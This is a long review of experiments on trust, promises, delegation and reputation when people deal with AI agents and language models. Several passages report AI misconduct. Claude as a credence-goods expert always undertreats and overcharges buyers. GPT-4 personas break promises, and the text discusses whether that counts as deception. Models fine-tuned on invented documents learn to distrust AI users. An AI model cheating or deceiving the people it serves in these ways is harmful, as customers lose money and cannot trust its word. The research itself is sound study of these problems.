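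### What strategies did people use?

People can cooperate at the same rate but follow different strategies. One person may always cooperate, while another cooperates only as long as the partner does. Anwar and Georgalos used a statistical method to estimate how many participants followed each of six strategies.

The method assumes that every participant follows one strategy but makes a mistake in each round with probability γ. If γ is 0.1 and a strategy predicts nine of a player's ten moves, the probability of seeing those moves is 0.9⁹ × 0.1. If another strategy predicts only seven, the probability is 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, which is 81 times smaller. The method calculates this probability for every player and strategy, then finds the mix of strategies and the error rate that make the observed moves most likely.

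| Estimated share of people | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

When players chatted before every round, an estimated 40% of people cooperated unconditionally with the AI and 15% with another person. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Tit for tat was the most common strategy with a human partner but was absent with the AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with a person and cooperate unconditionally with an AI.

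They themselves advise caution about that conclusion. Until somebody defects, always cooperating, tit for tat and grim trigger all call for the same move. In the group that chatted with the AI before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, so most rounds don't distinguish between these strategies. The AI also rarely defected first, so people had few chances to show whether they would retaliate.

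Another reason to doubt these estimates is that the two AI groups with chat cooperated at almost the same rate, yet the estimated strategy was mostly grim trigger in one and mostly something else in the other. The method also allows for mistakes in about 10% of rounds, so an "unconditional" cooperator may be someone who occasionally cheats and then goes back to cooperating. The data do clearly show that chat made constant defection rare.

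### Who kept their word?

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players wrote with what they did next. They report, as a finding about the human participants, that players honoured conditional promises to cooperate in 94% to 98% of cases but carried out threats to punish in only 50%.

The paper's appendix suggests otherwise, because the AI wrote nearly all of these statements. When players could chat before every round, 64% of the AI's turns in the conversation contained a threat (roughly 544 threats), compared with 1.6% of people's turns (roughly 14). The 50% figure covers 108 cases in which the partner had just defected, and it must mostly describe GPT-5.2. The same is true of the conditional promises.

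There is little evidence on whether people followed the rules they stated. In the group that chatted with the AI before every round, people stated a rule for their own play only 26 times and followed it in the next move 22 times. The AI followed its stated rule in 605 of the 655 cases that could be checked (92%).

People more often made simple promises about their next move. They did so in 27% of their turns with the AI and 45% of their turns with another person, perhaps because the AI had usually laid out a plan already and they only had to agree. They cooperated 85% of the time after making such a promise to another person and 78% of the time after making no promise, so the promise predicted little. The published figures for games with the AI combine people's promises with the AI's, so they don't show whether people kept their promises to the AI as often as those to other people.

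Players talked again before the next move, and the AI may have dropped a threat when the person apologised or proposed a fresh start, so a threat it didn't carry out was not necessarily a bluff. Without chat, the AI punished defections almost every time, for an average of 2.4 rounds.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Wang and colleagues found a machine penalty for two of their three personas, but Anwar and Georgalos found none. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

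| | Wang and colleagues | Anwar and Georgalos |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | New in every round | Same for about five rounds on average |
| Model | GPT-4 with one of three personas | GPT-5.2 with one fixed set of instructions |
| Conversation | Two messages from each player | Timed chat |
| Participants | Students in China, 2024 | Students in the UK, 2026 |

People cooperate with each other much more when they keep the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. But playing repeatedly with the same partner should raise cooperation with both people and machines, so it doesn't by itself explain why the gap between the two would close. In the S++ experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the penalty for machines lasted for 50 rounds with one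 partner.

Conversation alone doesn't reliably make people cooperate with an AI partner as much as with a human one. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) had 192 people play a one-round game with a person or a language model, and let half of them communicate first. Communication made cooperation 88% more likely with both kinds of partner, so people still cooperated less with the model. Across this experiment and a thirty-round game with 100 other participants, cooperation was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower with language models than with people.

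The penalty therefore appeared in long games without messages and in single rounds with them, but not when people could talk to a partner they would meet again. One explanation is that conversation corrects a mistaken belief that machines don't retaliate. If *q* is again the probability of retaliation, cheating once with the payoffs used by Anwar and Georgalos gains 7 points now and risks 13 in the next round, if there is one. It pays when

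7 > 0.8 × 13*q*, that is, when *q* < 0.67.

People may think a silent machine is less likely than that to retaliate, but GPT-5.2 told its partners what it would do. When it could chat only once, 98% of its turns contained a rule for its future play, most often tit for tat. A player who believed this had a selfish reason to cooperate. Such an announcement could not matter in the games of Wang and colleagues, because the partners would never meet again.

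This explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly, since Anwar and Georgalos did not ask people what they expected from the AI. It also does not explain why people cooperated with the fair agents as much as with other people, despite having no prospect of retaliation. The personas may matter, because GPT-5.2's conditional cooperation resembles the fair agent's more than the cooperative agent's. A version instructed to cooperate whatever happened might have fared worse in Britain too.

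Differences between the participants in the two studies could also contribute, though neither study can separate the effect of culture from that of two more years of experience with chatbots. The penalty does vary between countries, since Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese participants treated machines and people alike. An experiment that varied both conversation and repetition, with human and AI partners in every condition, could distinguish between the main explanations.

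### Deception, changes of mind and inconsistency

In games like these, deception means stating an intention that one does not hold. A player who writes "I'll cooperate" while planning to defect deceives her partner, even if she later cooperates. If she meant it when she wrote it but then changed her mind and defected, she broke a promise without deceiving her partner.

Counting broken promises can't show how many players lied, because a player who changes her mind after making a promise leaves her partner with the same outcome in that round as one who lied. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could ask each player privately, as she writes her message, which move she plans to make. She is lying if her plan contradicts her message, and she has changed her mind if her plan matches the message but her move doesn't.

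The definition is harder to apply to a machine, which may not have an intention in the ordinary sense. S# has something close to one, because its program selects a strategy and then chooses phrases that describe it. An experimenter can check those phrases against the strategy. A language model has no such record of its strategy. It produces the message and the move in separate steps, and the two may conflict without anything resembling a decision to cheat.

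The written reasoning of the agents built by Wang and colleagues can help distinguish deception from a change of mind. According to their preprint, the program prompted each agent to work out an ideal pair of moves before writing its first message. If an agent settled on defecting while its partner cooperated, then proposed that both cooperate, its message would count as deception. If it settled on mutual cooperation but later defected because it doubted its partner, that would be a change of mind. The raters attributed the fair agents' broken promises to avoiding risk or inequality, which fits a change of mind better. This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its move.

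Experimenters can save the conversation up to the decision and have the model choose 100 times from that point, which can help show whether a broken promise came from randomness in how the model generates its answers. If an agent that promised to cooperate does so in 80 runs, randomness explains some of its broken promises. If it defects in all 100, the cause is something other than randomness, and the experimenter has to look at what the agent wrote before making the promise.

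The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to deal with the same agent again. Suppose an AI agent promises the shop owner her translation by Friday and delivers it on Monday. If it accepted the job in good faith and then gave priority to a more urgent order, she might prevent another delay by agreeing on a penalty. If its answers are merely inconsistent, she can plan for occasional delays. But if it promises Friday to every customer because that wins orders, its record on small jobs is a poor guide to what it will do when a large one gives it more to gain.

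## People who let a language model write or decide for them

A freelancer who answers the shop owner's advertisement may have a language model write his reply, or let it set his price and decide how thoroughly to do the work. He still keeps the earnings, so anyone who cheats him can't use the excuse that only a machine is harmed. But the shop owner has to judge both the freelancer and his model. If the model makes the decisions, his honesty protects her only to the extent that his instructions to the model reflect it.

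### When ChatGPT decides for the partner

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how people treat a partner when ChatGPT makes the partner's decision. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games for money in pairs, and an early version of ChatGPT could replace the decision of one player in each pair. Chance determined whether it did so for some of these players, while others chose whether to hand the decision over. These players kept their earnings whether or not ChatGPT decided for them.

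The games included the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, the ultimatum game and a coordination game. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 10 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the coordination game, both players name one of five planets and earn more if they name the same one. Players who would be told whether a person or ChatGPT had made the other player's decision gave two answers in each game, one in case the person had decided and one in case ChatGPT had.

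| What people did | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Points returned in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Points offered in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

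Distrust matters more here than in the silent games of Karpus and colleagues, where first movers trusted machines about as often as they trusted people. Participants rated ChatGPT as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and they cooperated less in Stag Hunt, where nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. But the amount people returned in the trust game fell by only 8%, whereas reciprocation fell by more than half in Karpus and colleagues' version. People may have stayed considerate because they knew a real person would receive the money, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

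People's distrust of ChatGPT was only partly justified. It returned little in the trust game, so people were right to send it less money. But it always cooperated in Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and it was generous in the ultimatum game. In these three games, its generosity raised average earnings by more than people's reactions lowered them. A player who defected in Stag Hunt out of distrust earned 5 points instead of 8, and left the person ChatGPT played for with 1 instead of 8.

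There is little sign that people punish a partner for choosing to hand a decision to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues combined all decisions into an index of how much those decisions raised the players' payoffs. The index was 0.04 lower for ChatGPT than for a human when ChatGPT was brought in by chance, and 0.08 lower when the partner had chosen it. Part of the larger gap arose because people treated partners slightly better if those partners had kept the decision. The partner's choice had no significant effect on a separate index of prosocial behaviour.

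Tailoring ChatGPT to its user did not make others treat it any better. Some participants answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and the experimenters had ChatGPT imitate a person with those preferences. Participants doubted that even this version represented its user adequately.

### Hiding the use of ChatGPT

Participants handed 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would know and 41% when their partner would not. The small difference suggests that some people expected worse treatment if they delegated openly. They delegated most often when deciding whether to send money in the trust game (51% openly, 55% secretly) and least often in Stag Hunt (24% and 28%). Participants who delegated did not have to write a short justification, so these rates may overstate how much they wanted ChatGPT's judgement.

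People who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as if they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. This is surprising because someone who trusts people 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time, and who believes there is a 41% chance that ChatGPT is deciding, would trust about 5 percentage points less often than with a person if she weighted the two rates by that chance. Dvorak and colleagues found no such drop in any of the games.

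The design may have contributed to this contrast. Participants who gave separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT, one after the other, may have felt encouraged to treat them differently, while those who did not know who would decide gave only one answer.

Delegated decisions are hard to recognise, but easier when people can read the reasons for them. Dvorak and colleagues paid another 647 people to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. When participants saw only the decisions, they beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma (56% correct), because ChatGPT never defected. When they could also read the reasons given for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game, because ChatGPT's reasons were usually more technical than people's.

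### When others may consult AI

The mere possibility that others use AI can reduce cooperation. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied people who played in groups and could not use AI themselves. In some groups, the other members could consult AI but still made their own decisions.

One of the two games was a public goods game, in which people contribute to a common pot that the experimenter increases and shares among everyone. If four players share a doubled pot, for example, each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor but earns the group two. The other was a weakest-link game, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. If each player earns twice the lowest effort minus her own, for example, everyone earns 7 when all choose an effort of 7. But a player who expects somebody to choose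 3 should also choose 3, because she would then earn 3 points instead of losing 1.

Atella-Suri and Kube found that people contributed less and made less effort when other members of their group could consult AI. Participants expected less of those members, considered lower contributions appropriate and felt more distant from them. The share of people who match what others do remained largely stable, which suggests that people were as willing as before to match others but expected less from them. The lower effort in the weakest-link game especially supports this explanation, because a player in that game gains nothing by making less effort than the rest of the group.

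People who were unsure about ChatGPT in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues did not react this way. One possible reason is that they all had a turn with AI support, whereas participants in the newer experiment faced others who had a tool they lacked. Unequal access could create distance between people even if nobody dislikes AI. The newer experiment also used groups, in which one unhelpful member can spoil the result for everyone else.

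People who let machines act for them can be more cooperative than others expect. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six had to collect a target sum over ten rounds or face a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. Thirteen of the 15 groups whose members chose simple rule-based programs to play for them reached the target, compared with eight of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, but participants were wrong to believe that the programs contributed less than people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation can work as a commitment, because players who have handed over the decision can't give in to temptation later.

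### Promises written by ChatGPT

A person can also keep the decision and let a model write only the promise. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Trust in times of AI*, with 1,082 people playing Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game. Player A stays out or goes in, and player B then decides whether to roll a die that will probably pay A. Some B players could write A a message. Others could either write their own message or pick one of five promises that ChatGPT had written.

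Bogliacino and colleagues chose these promises after asking 99 people to tell ChatGPT's messages from human ones. On average, these people got 3.2 of six messages right, about the same as guessing. The experimenters kept promises that many of them had taken for human. In the main experiment, A players knew that B might have used a ready-made promise and that no more than half of the people in the test had recognised these promises as AI-generated, but they did not know who had written the message they received.

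| | No messages | B can write a message | B can also pick a ChatGPT promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A players who went in | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| B players who rolled | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| B players who made a promise | (none) | 56% | 82% |
| A players who went in after a promise | (none) | 62% | 57% |
| B players who rolled after a promise | (none) | 79% | 78% |

B players kept ready-made promises as often as they kept promises of their own. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected untrustworthy players to prefer the ready-made ones, which would have made those promises less reliable. The menu made promising almost effortless, and only about one in ten of those who promised wrote their own text. But B still chose the promise and knew that A might rely on it. B players who made promises gave similar estimates of how much A counted on them with and without the menu (63% and 61%), so according to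 the guilt model, they should have felt about equally bound.

The menu also raised the share of B players who rolled by 10 percentage points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The increase in promises explains about 4 to 8 of these points, depending on whether the gap in rolling between players who promised and those who didn't is measured in the groups with the menu or those without it. The rest comes mainly from B players who made no promise, who rolled more often with the menu than without it.

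The evidence that people believed the promises less is weaker than Bogliacino and colleagues suggest. The drop from 62% to 57% could easily be due to chance. A players who had read a promise estimated that fewer B players would roll (57% instead of 63%), but this difference was not quite significant either. In the groups with the menu, A players trusted promises that B had written himself no more than ChatGPT's, as one would expect if they couldn't tell the two apart. An honest person who writes his own message may therefore be trusted less because readers suspect that a machine wrote it.

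A players were even less trusting when B could have picked a promise but sent no message. Only nine of 32 went in, although about two thirds of these silent B players rolled. A players may have reasoned that someone who wouldn't even click on a promise didn't intend to keep one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that making promises easy can harm people who don't make any.

People who choose messages from a fixed menu can't ask a model for a promise that answers a particular doubt. In *AI-Powered Promises*, Greevink (2023) registered an experiment for 320 students in which player B can ask GPT-4 for help writing a message to player A, and both players know this. Greevink planned to record whether B rewrites the model's text and how strongly A suspects that GPT wrote the message. The experiment could show whether people feel more bound by a promise they have worked on themselves.

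### Experts who know more than their customers

A credence good is a product or service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether she got what she needed or paid the right price. A driver whose car works again after a repair may never learn whether she needed the new part on her bill, or whether the mechanic fitted it. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers also sell credence goods, and people increasingly ask language models for the same kinds of advice.

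*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies a market in which four buyers each choose one of four experts or stay away. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, which only an expert can diagnose. Solving the problem is worth 10 points to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves only a small problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves either. A buyer who stays away gets 1.6 points. Experts post their prices before buyers choose.

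Suppose an expert charges 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one.

| Buyer's problem | Treatment given | Price charged | Buyer earns | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cheap | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Small | Cheap | 8 (overcharging) | 2 | 6 |
| Big | Expensive | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Big | Cheap | 8 (undertreatment) | −8 | 6 |

An overcharged buyer loses 4 points without noticing, because her problem is gone. With an honest expert, a buyer earns 4 points on average. With one who always gives the cheap treatment and charges 8, she loses an average of 3. If *q* is the probability that the expert is honest, she should choose him when

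4*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 1.6, that is, when *q* > 0.66.

Erlei compared human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Claude was told to maximise its earnings, which went to the people it played for. Buyers knew which kind of expert they faced. In one version of the market, experts could treat and charge as they liked. In another, a liability rule forced them to solve the buyer's problem, but they could still overcharge. The table shows the results for Claude when it had no data from earlier games.

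| Market | Buyers who chose an expert | Earnings of four buyers | Earnings of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, no rule | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude, no rule | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Human experts, liable | 78% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude, liable | 78% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Buyers had good reason to be wary of Claude. Without a rule, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, whereas only 15% to 20% of human experts chose to overcharge. The four buyers in Claude's market earned less in total than the 6.4 points they would have earned if they had all stayed away. The experts Claude played for earned more than human experts, even though fewer buyers came. People who sell advice therefore have a reason to use such a model even when it makes their customers worse off.

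Once experts were liable, buyers chose Claude as often as they chose people. They seem to have avoided it earlier because it could cheat them badly, not because they disliked dealing with a machine. Even with liability, Claude still charged the higher price whatever the problem was.

### Disclosing what the model should aim for

In a further experiment, Erlei let human experts decide whether to let Claude set their prices and choose their treatments. A large majority did. Some could only use a version that maximised their own earnings, while others could choose its objective, and those given the choice delegated even more often. The most common objectives were maximising the expert's own earnings and maximising the combined earnings of expert and buyer. About a fifth chose fairness between expert and buyer.

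Buyers always saw which experts had delegated to Claude, but only some buyers saw the objective the expert had given it. The experiment can therefore separate the effects of these two kinds of information. The table shows the results without a liability rule.

| Claude's objective | Shown to buyers | Buyers who chose an expert | Average buyer earned | Average expert earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
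| Always the expert's earnings | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Always the expert's earnings | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Knowing that a machine was involved did not protect buyers. When every delegating expert used a selfish Claude and buyers didn't know it was selfish, they earned less than the 1.6 points they would have got by staying away. The selfish Claude attracted them with a top price of only 5, but it always gave the cheap treatment, so a buyer gained 5 points if her problem was small and lost 5 if it was big, for an average of zero. When buyers could see Claude's objective, the share choosing a human expert rose from 20% to 53%.

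When experts could choose Claude's objective, disclosing it helped the experts whose Claude took buyers into account. With disclosure, the share of buyers who picked a selfish Claude fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Human experts also lost customers, presumably because they had no comparable way to show their intentions.

If the expert's Claude maximises combined earnings, it will avoid undertreating the buyer but may still overcharge her. Undertreatment, the worst outcome for her, lowers the total because she loses 10 points to save the expert 4. Overcharging only moves money between the players, so the total stays the same. At prices of 4 and 8, a buyer who trusts Claude only to treat her properly, and always pays 8, still earns 2 points, slightly more than by staying away.

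Telling people that an AI is deciding affects trust differently from telling them its objective. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, learning that ChatGPT was deciding made people less cooperative, even in games where it always cooperated. In Erlei's experiment, seeing Claude's objective made buyers more willing to deal with some versions of it and less willing to deal with others. Selectors in the partner selection game could learn over many rounds what a label meant. Erlei's buyers had no such experience, but seeing the objective gave them some of the same information. The EU rule that AI systems must be disclosed does not by itself give customers this information.

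Experts earned the most when a selfish objective was hidden, so they have little reason to reveal it and some reason to lie about it. Buyers in the experiment could rely on what they saw because Erlei controlled the information. In an ordinary market, buyers would have little reason to believe an expert who says the model looks after their interests too, unless somebody checks the instructions. Erlei's experts also did not know that buyers might see the objective they chose. If they had known, more of them might have picked one that appealed to buyers, and some might have looked for ways to profit from that choice, such as overcharging.

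Even a truthful objective doesn't guarantee good conduct. Erlei also simulated markets in which Claude played both sides and experts could charge only for the treatment they gave. When told to care only about fairness, Claude still gave buyers with big problems the cheap treatment about half the time. When given no objective, it tended to cheat. A liability rule raised the market's efficiency by about 35 percentage points, while disclosing the objectives that experts had chosen raised it by about 20. The liability rule also works even if buyers know nothing about the model's instructions.

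## Reputation in groups of people and machines

A customer who can't check an agent's instructions may still be able to find out how it treated earlier customers. If a shop owner reads that an agent has delivered forty translations on time, she has some reason to trust it, whatever its instructions. Reputation also gives candidates a reason to behave well, but only if people reward a good record. They may not reward a machine's record as they would a person's.

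Under direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them. Indirect reciprocity rewards help given to others, so it can work between people who will never meet again. It works best when each person has an individual record and not just a group reputation.

### Giving in a chain

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested whether indirect reciprocity persists when some players are bots. They assigned 2,192 people in the United States to four-player chains, each with two people and two bots. In separate work, they studied how dealing with a bot affects the way people treat the next person.

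In each round, a player had 10 tokens and could give any number of them to one neighbour. Tokens doubled in value when given. Before deciding, she saw how many tokens that neighbour had given to someone else. The neighbour on her other side then saw her gift before deciding how much to give her. Nobody could repay a gift directly, so a generous player could gain only through her reputation.

Harrell and Traeger told about half of the participants that two of the other players were bots and marked the bots with an icon. They told the rest that everyone was human, although their chains also contained two bots. The bots gave a neighbour exactly as many tokens as that neighbour had given to someone else, a fixed rule that did not involve a language model.

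People gave 0.54 tokens less, out of 10, when they knew about the bots. Adding up the terms of the published regression shows where the drop came from.

| Player gives to | Player receives from | Change in her gift when she knows about the bots |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A bot | −0.02 tokens |
| A bot | A person | −0.66 tokens |
| A bot | A bot | −0.75 tokens |

People gave less to bots, but it hardly mattered whether a bot or a person would judge their own gift. When asked midway through the game, they also said they were about as concerned for their reputation as those who thought everyone was human. However, they rated bots as less deserving of help than people who had given the same amount, and accounting for these ratings cut the additional drop for bots from 0.73 tokens to 0.38. The ratings can't prove that people gave bots less because they considered them undeserving, since someone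 who already means to give a bot little may also call it undeserving. Harrell and Traeger did not tell participants what happened to the bots' earnings, and some may have thought that a bot has no use for money.

Bots in fact rewarded generosity more than people did. For each token a player gave, a bot gave her one of its own, which was worth 2 to her after doubling. A person gave her only about 0.38 tokens more, worth 0.76. By this estimate, a selfish player should have given everything if a bot was judging her and nothing if a person was. Participants couldn't discover this, because they never saw how much they had received.

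### Credit for helping a bot

In the chain, each gift both rewarded a neighbour's reputation and built the giver's own. Harrell and Traeger separated these two effects in another experiment. Each of 1,985 people decided 16 times whether to keep one token or give it away. A token again doubled when given away, and the labels were always truthful.

Participants made four of the decisions in private. In four others, a third player would learn what the participant had done and could then help her. This audience multiplied the odds of giving by about three when the recipient was a person and about five when it was a bot, but people still gave much less to bots. As in the chain, it didn't matter whether the audience was a person or a bot. The private decisions always came first, so the order may explain part of the increase.

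In the remaining eight decisions, participants learned whether another player had helped somebody else and then decided whether to help that player.

| What the other player had done | Participants who helped if the player was a person | Participants who helped if the player was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to a person | 68% | 43% |
| Gave to a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused to give to a person | 16% | 12% |
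| Refused to give to a bot | 22% | 11% |

A good record helped bots. Participants gave to a generous bot about twice as often as to a selfish person, so they cared more about a partner's record than about whether the partner was a person or a bot. But they gave much more help to a generous person than to an equally generous bot.

People also got less credit for how they treated bots. Giving to another person, rather than refusing, raised a person's own chance of receiving help by 52 percentage points. Since help was worth 2 tokens, that increase was worth 1.04 tokens, slightly more than the 1 token given up. Giving to a bot raised the chance by only 41 points, worth 0.82 tokens, which is less than the token given up. If others behaved like these participants, someone who cared only about money would have earned most by helping people and refusing bots.

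Participants in both experiments could not choose their partners, whom the experimenters assigned. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people who could choose might build their reputations by helping only other people, and leave the bots to deal with each other. That would protect generosity among people, but it would hurt everyone wherever people and bots need to work together.

### Punishing people who do not share with bots

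Groups also maintain cooperation by punishing those who refuse to help. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied helping and punishment in a game where a helper decides whether to split her money evenly with a beneficiary who has none. If she keeps it all, a punisher can give up a quarter of his own money to take away half of hers. A trustor then learns what either the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to entrust to that player.

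Trustors were always people, but bots could fill the other roles. Participants knew the bots only by the word "Bot" and a picture of a robot. The main study analysed the choices of 3,761 people. The table shows what changed when the beneficiary was a bot and everyone else was human.

| | Beneficiary is a person | Beneficiary is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
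| Share of their money that trustors sent to a helper who had shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of their money that trustors sent to a helper who had not shared | 14% | 27% |
| Additional trust that a punisher earned by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Makovi and colleagues suggest that these differences reinforce each other. People may share less with bots because they risk less punishment and less loss of trust if they refuse to share. Punishers may ignore such refusals because punishing them does little for their own reputation. The experiment measured each step separately, so it doesn't prove that one causes the next.

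Whether the recipient was a person or a bot mainly affected how harshly trustors treated people who refused to share. The small difference in how they treated people who had shared with a person and people who had shared with a bot could be due to chance. A shop owner who refuses to pay an AI agent might therefore damage her reputation less than if she refused to pay a freelancer.

People held bot helpers to nearly the same standard as human helpers. Punishers punished 42% of bots that refused to share with a person and 48% of people who refused, a difference that could be due to chance. But sharing increased trust somewhat less for bots (45 points) than for people (54 points).

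Makovi and colleagues asked whether people were unsure what others considered right. In a separate study, trustors who thought that most people approved of sharing distinguished more sharply between helpers who shared and those who didn't. In two further studies, the researchers told trustors that most people approved of sharing, to see whether this would change how trustors treated bots and those who dealt with bots.

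One of these studies invited earlier trustors back after about a year and told them that 93% of people thought helpers should share in their particular situation. The trust that bots earned by sharing with a person rose from 44 to 55 points, but the message had no clear effect on the trust that people earned by sharing with a bot. The other study assigned the message at random. People who shared with a bot gained 46 points of trust with the message and 37 without it, while the trust earned by bots that shared did not clearly change.

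When Makovi and colleagues combined the two studies, the message had a positive effect for people who shared with bots, but the effect for bots themselves could still be zero. The analyses also left out participants who doubted the message, which could exaggerate the effect because those who remained may be more trusting in general. Stating the shared norm therefore seems to narrow the gap, but not reliably. It may still work better than telling people that they benefit from cooperating with a bot, which changed nothing in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues.

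### Five candidates with one reputation

In these experiments each player had a record of his own, however short, whereas the human candidates in the selection game shared one reputation.

In the earlier example of five people competing with five bots, a person who raised his return from 12 points to 14 earned less unless the others raised theirs too. Individual records would change this, as the average earnings per round in the table show.

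| | Candidate who raised his return | Each of the other four people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone still returns 12 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| He returns 14, and selectors know only the average for people | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| He returns 14, and selectors know each person's record | 10.6 | 8.7 |

Without individual records, his generosity raises the combined earnings of the five by about 0.6 points, but he loses 0.7. With individual records, he gains 1.6 points, partly because his rivals earn less, so they have a reason to return more too. If they didn't change what they return, he would earn the most by returning 16 points.

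A simple condition shows why the size of the group matters. Let *n* candidates share a reputation, let *r* be what they return now, and let *g* be the proportion by which their chance of being chosen rises when their average return rises by one point. A candidate who returns one more point gives up 1/(30 − *r*) of what he keeps and raises the average by only 1/*n*, so returning more pays him when, roughly,

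*g*/*n* > 1/(30 − *r*).

In the example, *g* is about 9% and the right-hand side is 1/18, or 5.6%. One candidate acting alone gains 9%/5, or less than 2%, so holding back is the better choice. If all five agreed to return one more point, each would gain the full 9%.

A company that runs all five bots doesn't have this problem. It pays for every copy's generosity and collects the whole benefit, as if all five had made an agreement. But if five companies each run one bot, and customers see each bot only as "an AI agent", each company has the same reason as the human candidates to be less generous.

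### Judging all copies of a model alike

A group's reputation is a better guide to its individual members when they are copies of one model than when they are people. Two copies with the same instructions and information differ only through randomness, so experience with one is almost as good as experience with the other.

This reasoning fails when the agents have different instructions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 almost always cooperated when given one persona and usually defected when given another. A customer who knows only that both agents run on GPT-4 has little basis for predicting what either will do.

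Reputation can also fail when an owner trains a model further. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, on invented documents about the people who use AI assistants. One set of documents described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit them. In a trust game with a person who had cheated ten earlier partners, the copy trained on documents about helpful users risked $4.30 of its $10, and the other risked 8 cents.

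A new version of a model may also behave differently from the old one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed very different rules when judging whether someone deserved a good reputation. An owner can switch versions or rewrite the instructions overnight and keep the agent's name, so even a long record may not reflect how the agent behaves now.

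Many good experiences with one company's copies are weaker evidence about other companies than they seem. Suppose each company's agents are either all honest or all dishonest, and the shop owner starts out considering every possible share of honest companies equally likely. After *n* companies have all proved honest, the chance that the next one is honest is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If ten companies each make one honest delivery, this chance is 11/12, or 92%. If one company makes all ten, *n* is only 1 and the chance is 2/3, although she can rely on the agents of the company she has tested.

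A useful record would therefore identify the owner and show when the model or its instructions changed.

### Language models as judges of a record

The shop owner might let a language model read the reviews and recommend a partner. How the model evaluates a candidate's record would then affect which candidates get work.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by showing models three or ten of a partner's past exchanges and changing only the description of the partner. The model played first in a trust game and could send up to $10. In one version, a random device decided how much came back, but the other player still kept the rest. The table shows how much the two kinds of trained copy sent after seeing ten past exchanges.

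| Partner and record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of AI assistants, generous record | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, generous record | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The copies trained on exploitative users sent an AI user about half as much as they sent a person with the same good record. Both kinds of copy predicted almost the same return from that AI user, about $15 on $10, so the distrust showed only in how much they sent. The copies still differed when a person's record was marked as verified by the platform.

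More evidence did not always lead to better decisions. After three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of copy sent a person nothing, but after ten, the copies trained on helpful users sent $4.30. Some results also changed when Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo. The copies trained on exploitative users again sent more to a device with a bad record than to a person with one, but they no longer sent the device more than the copies trained on helpful users did.

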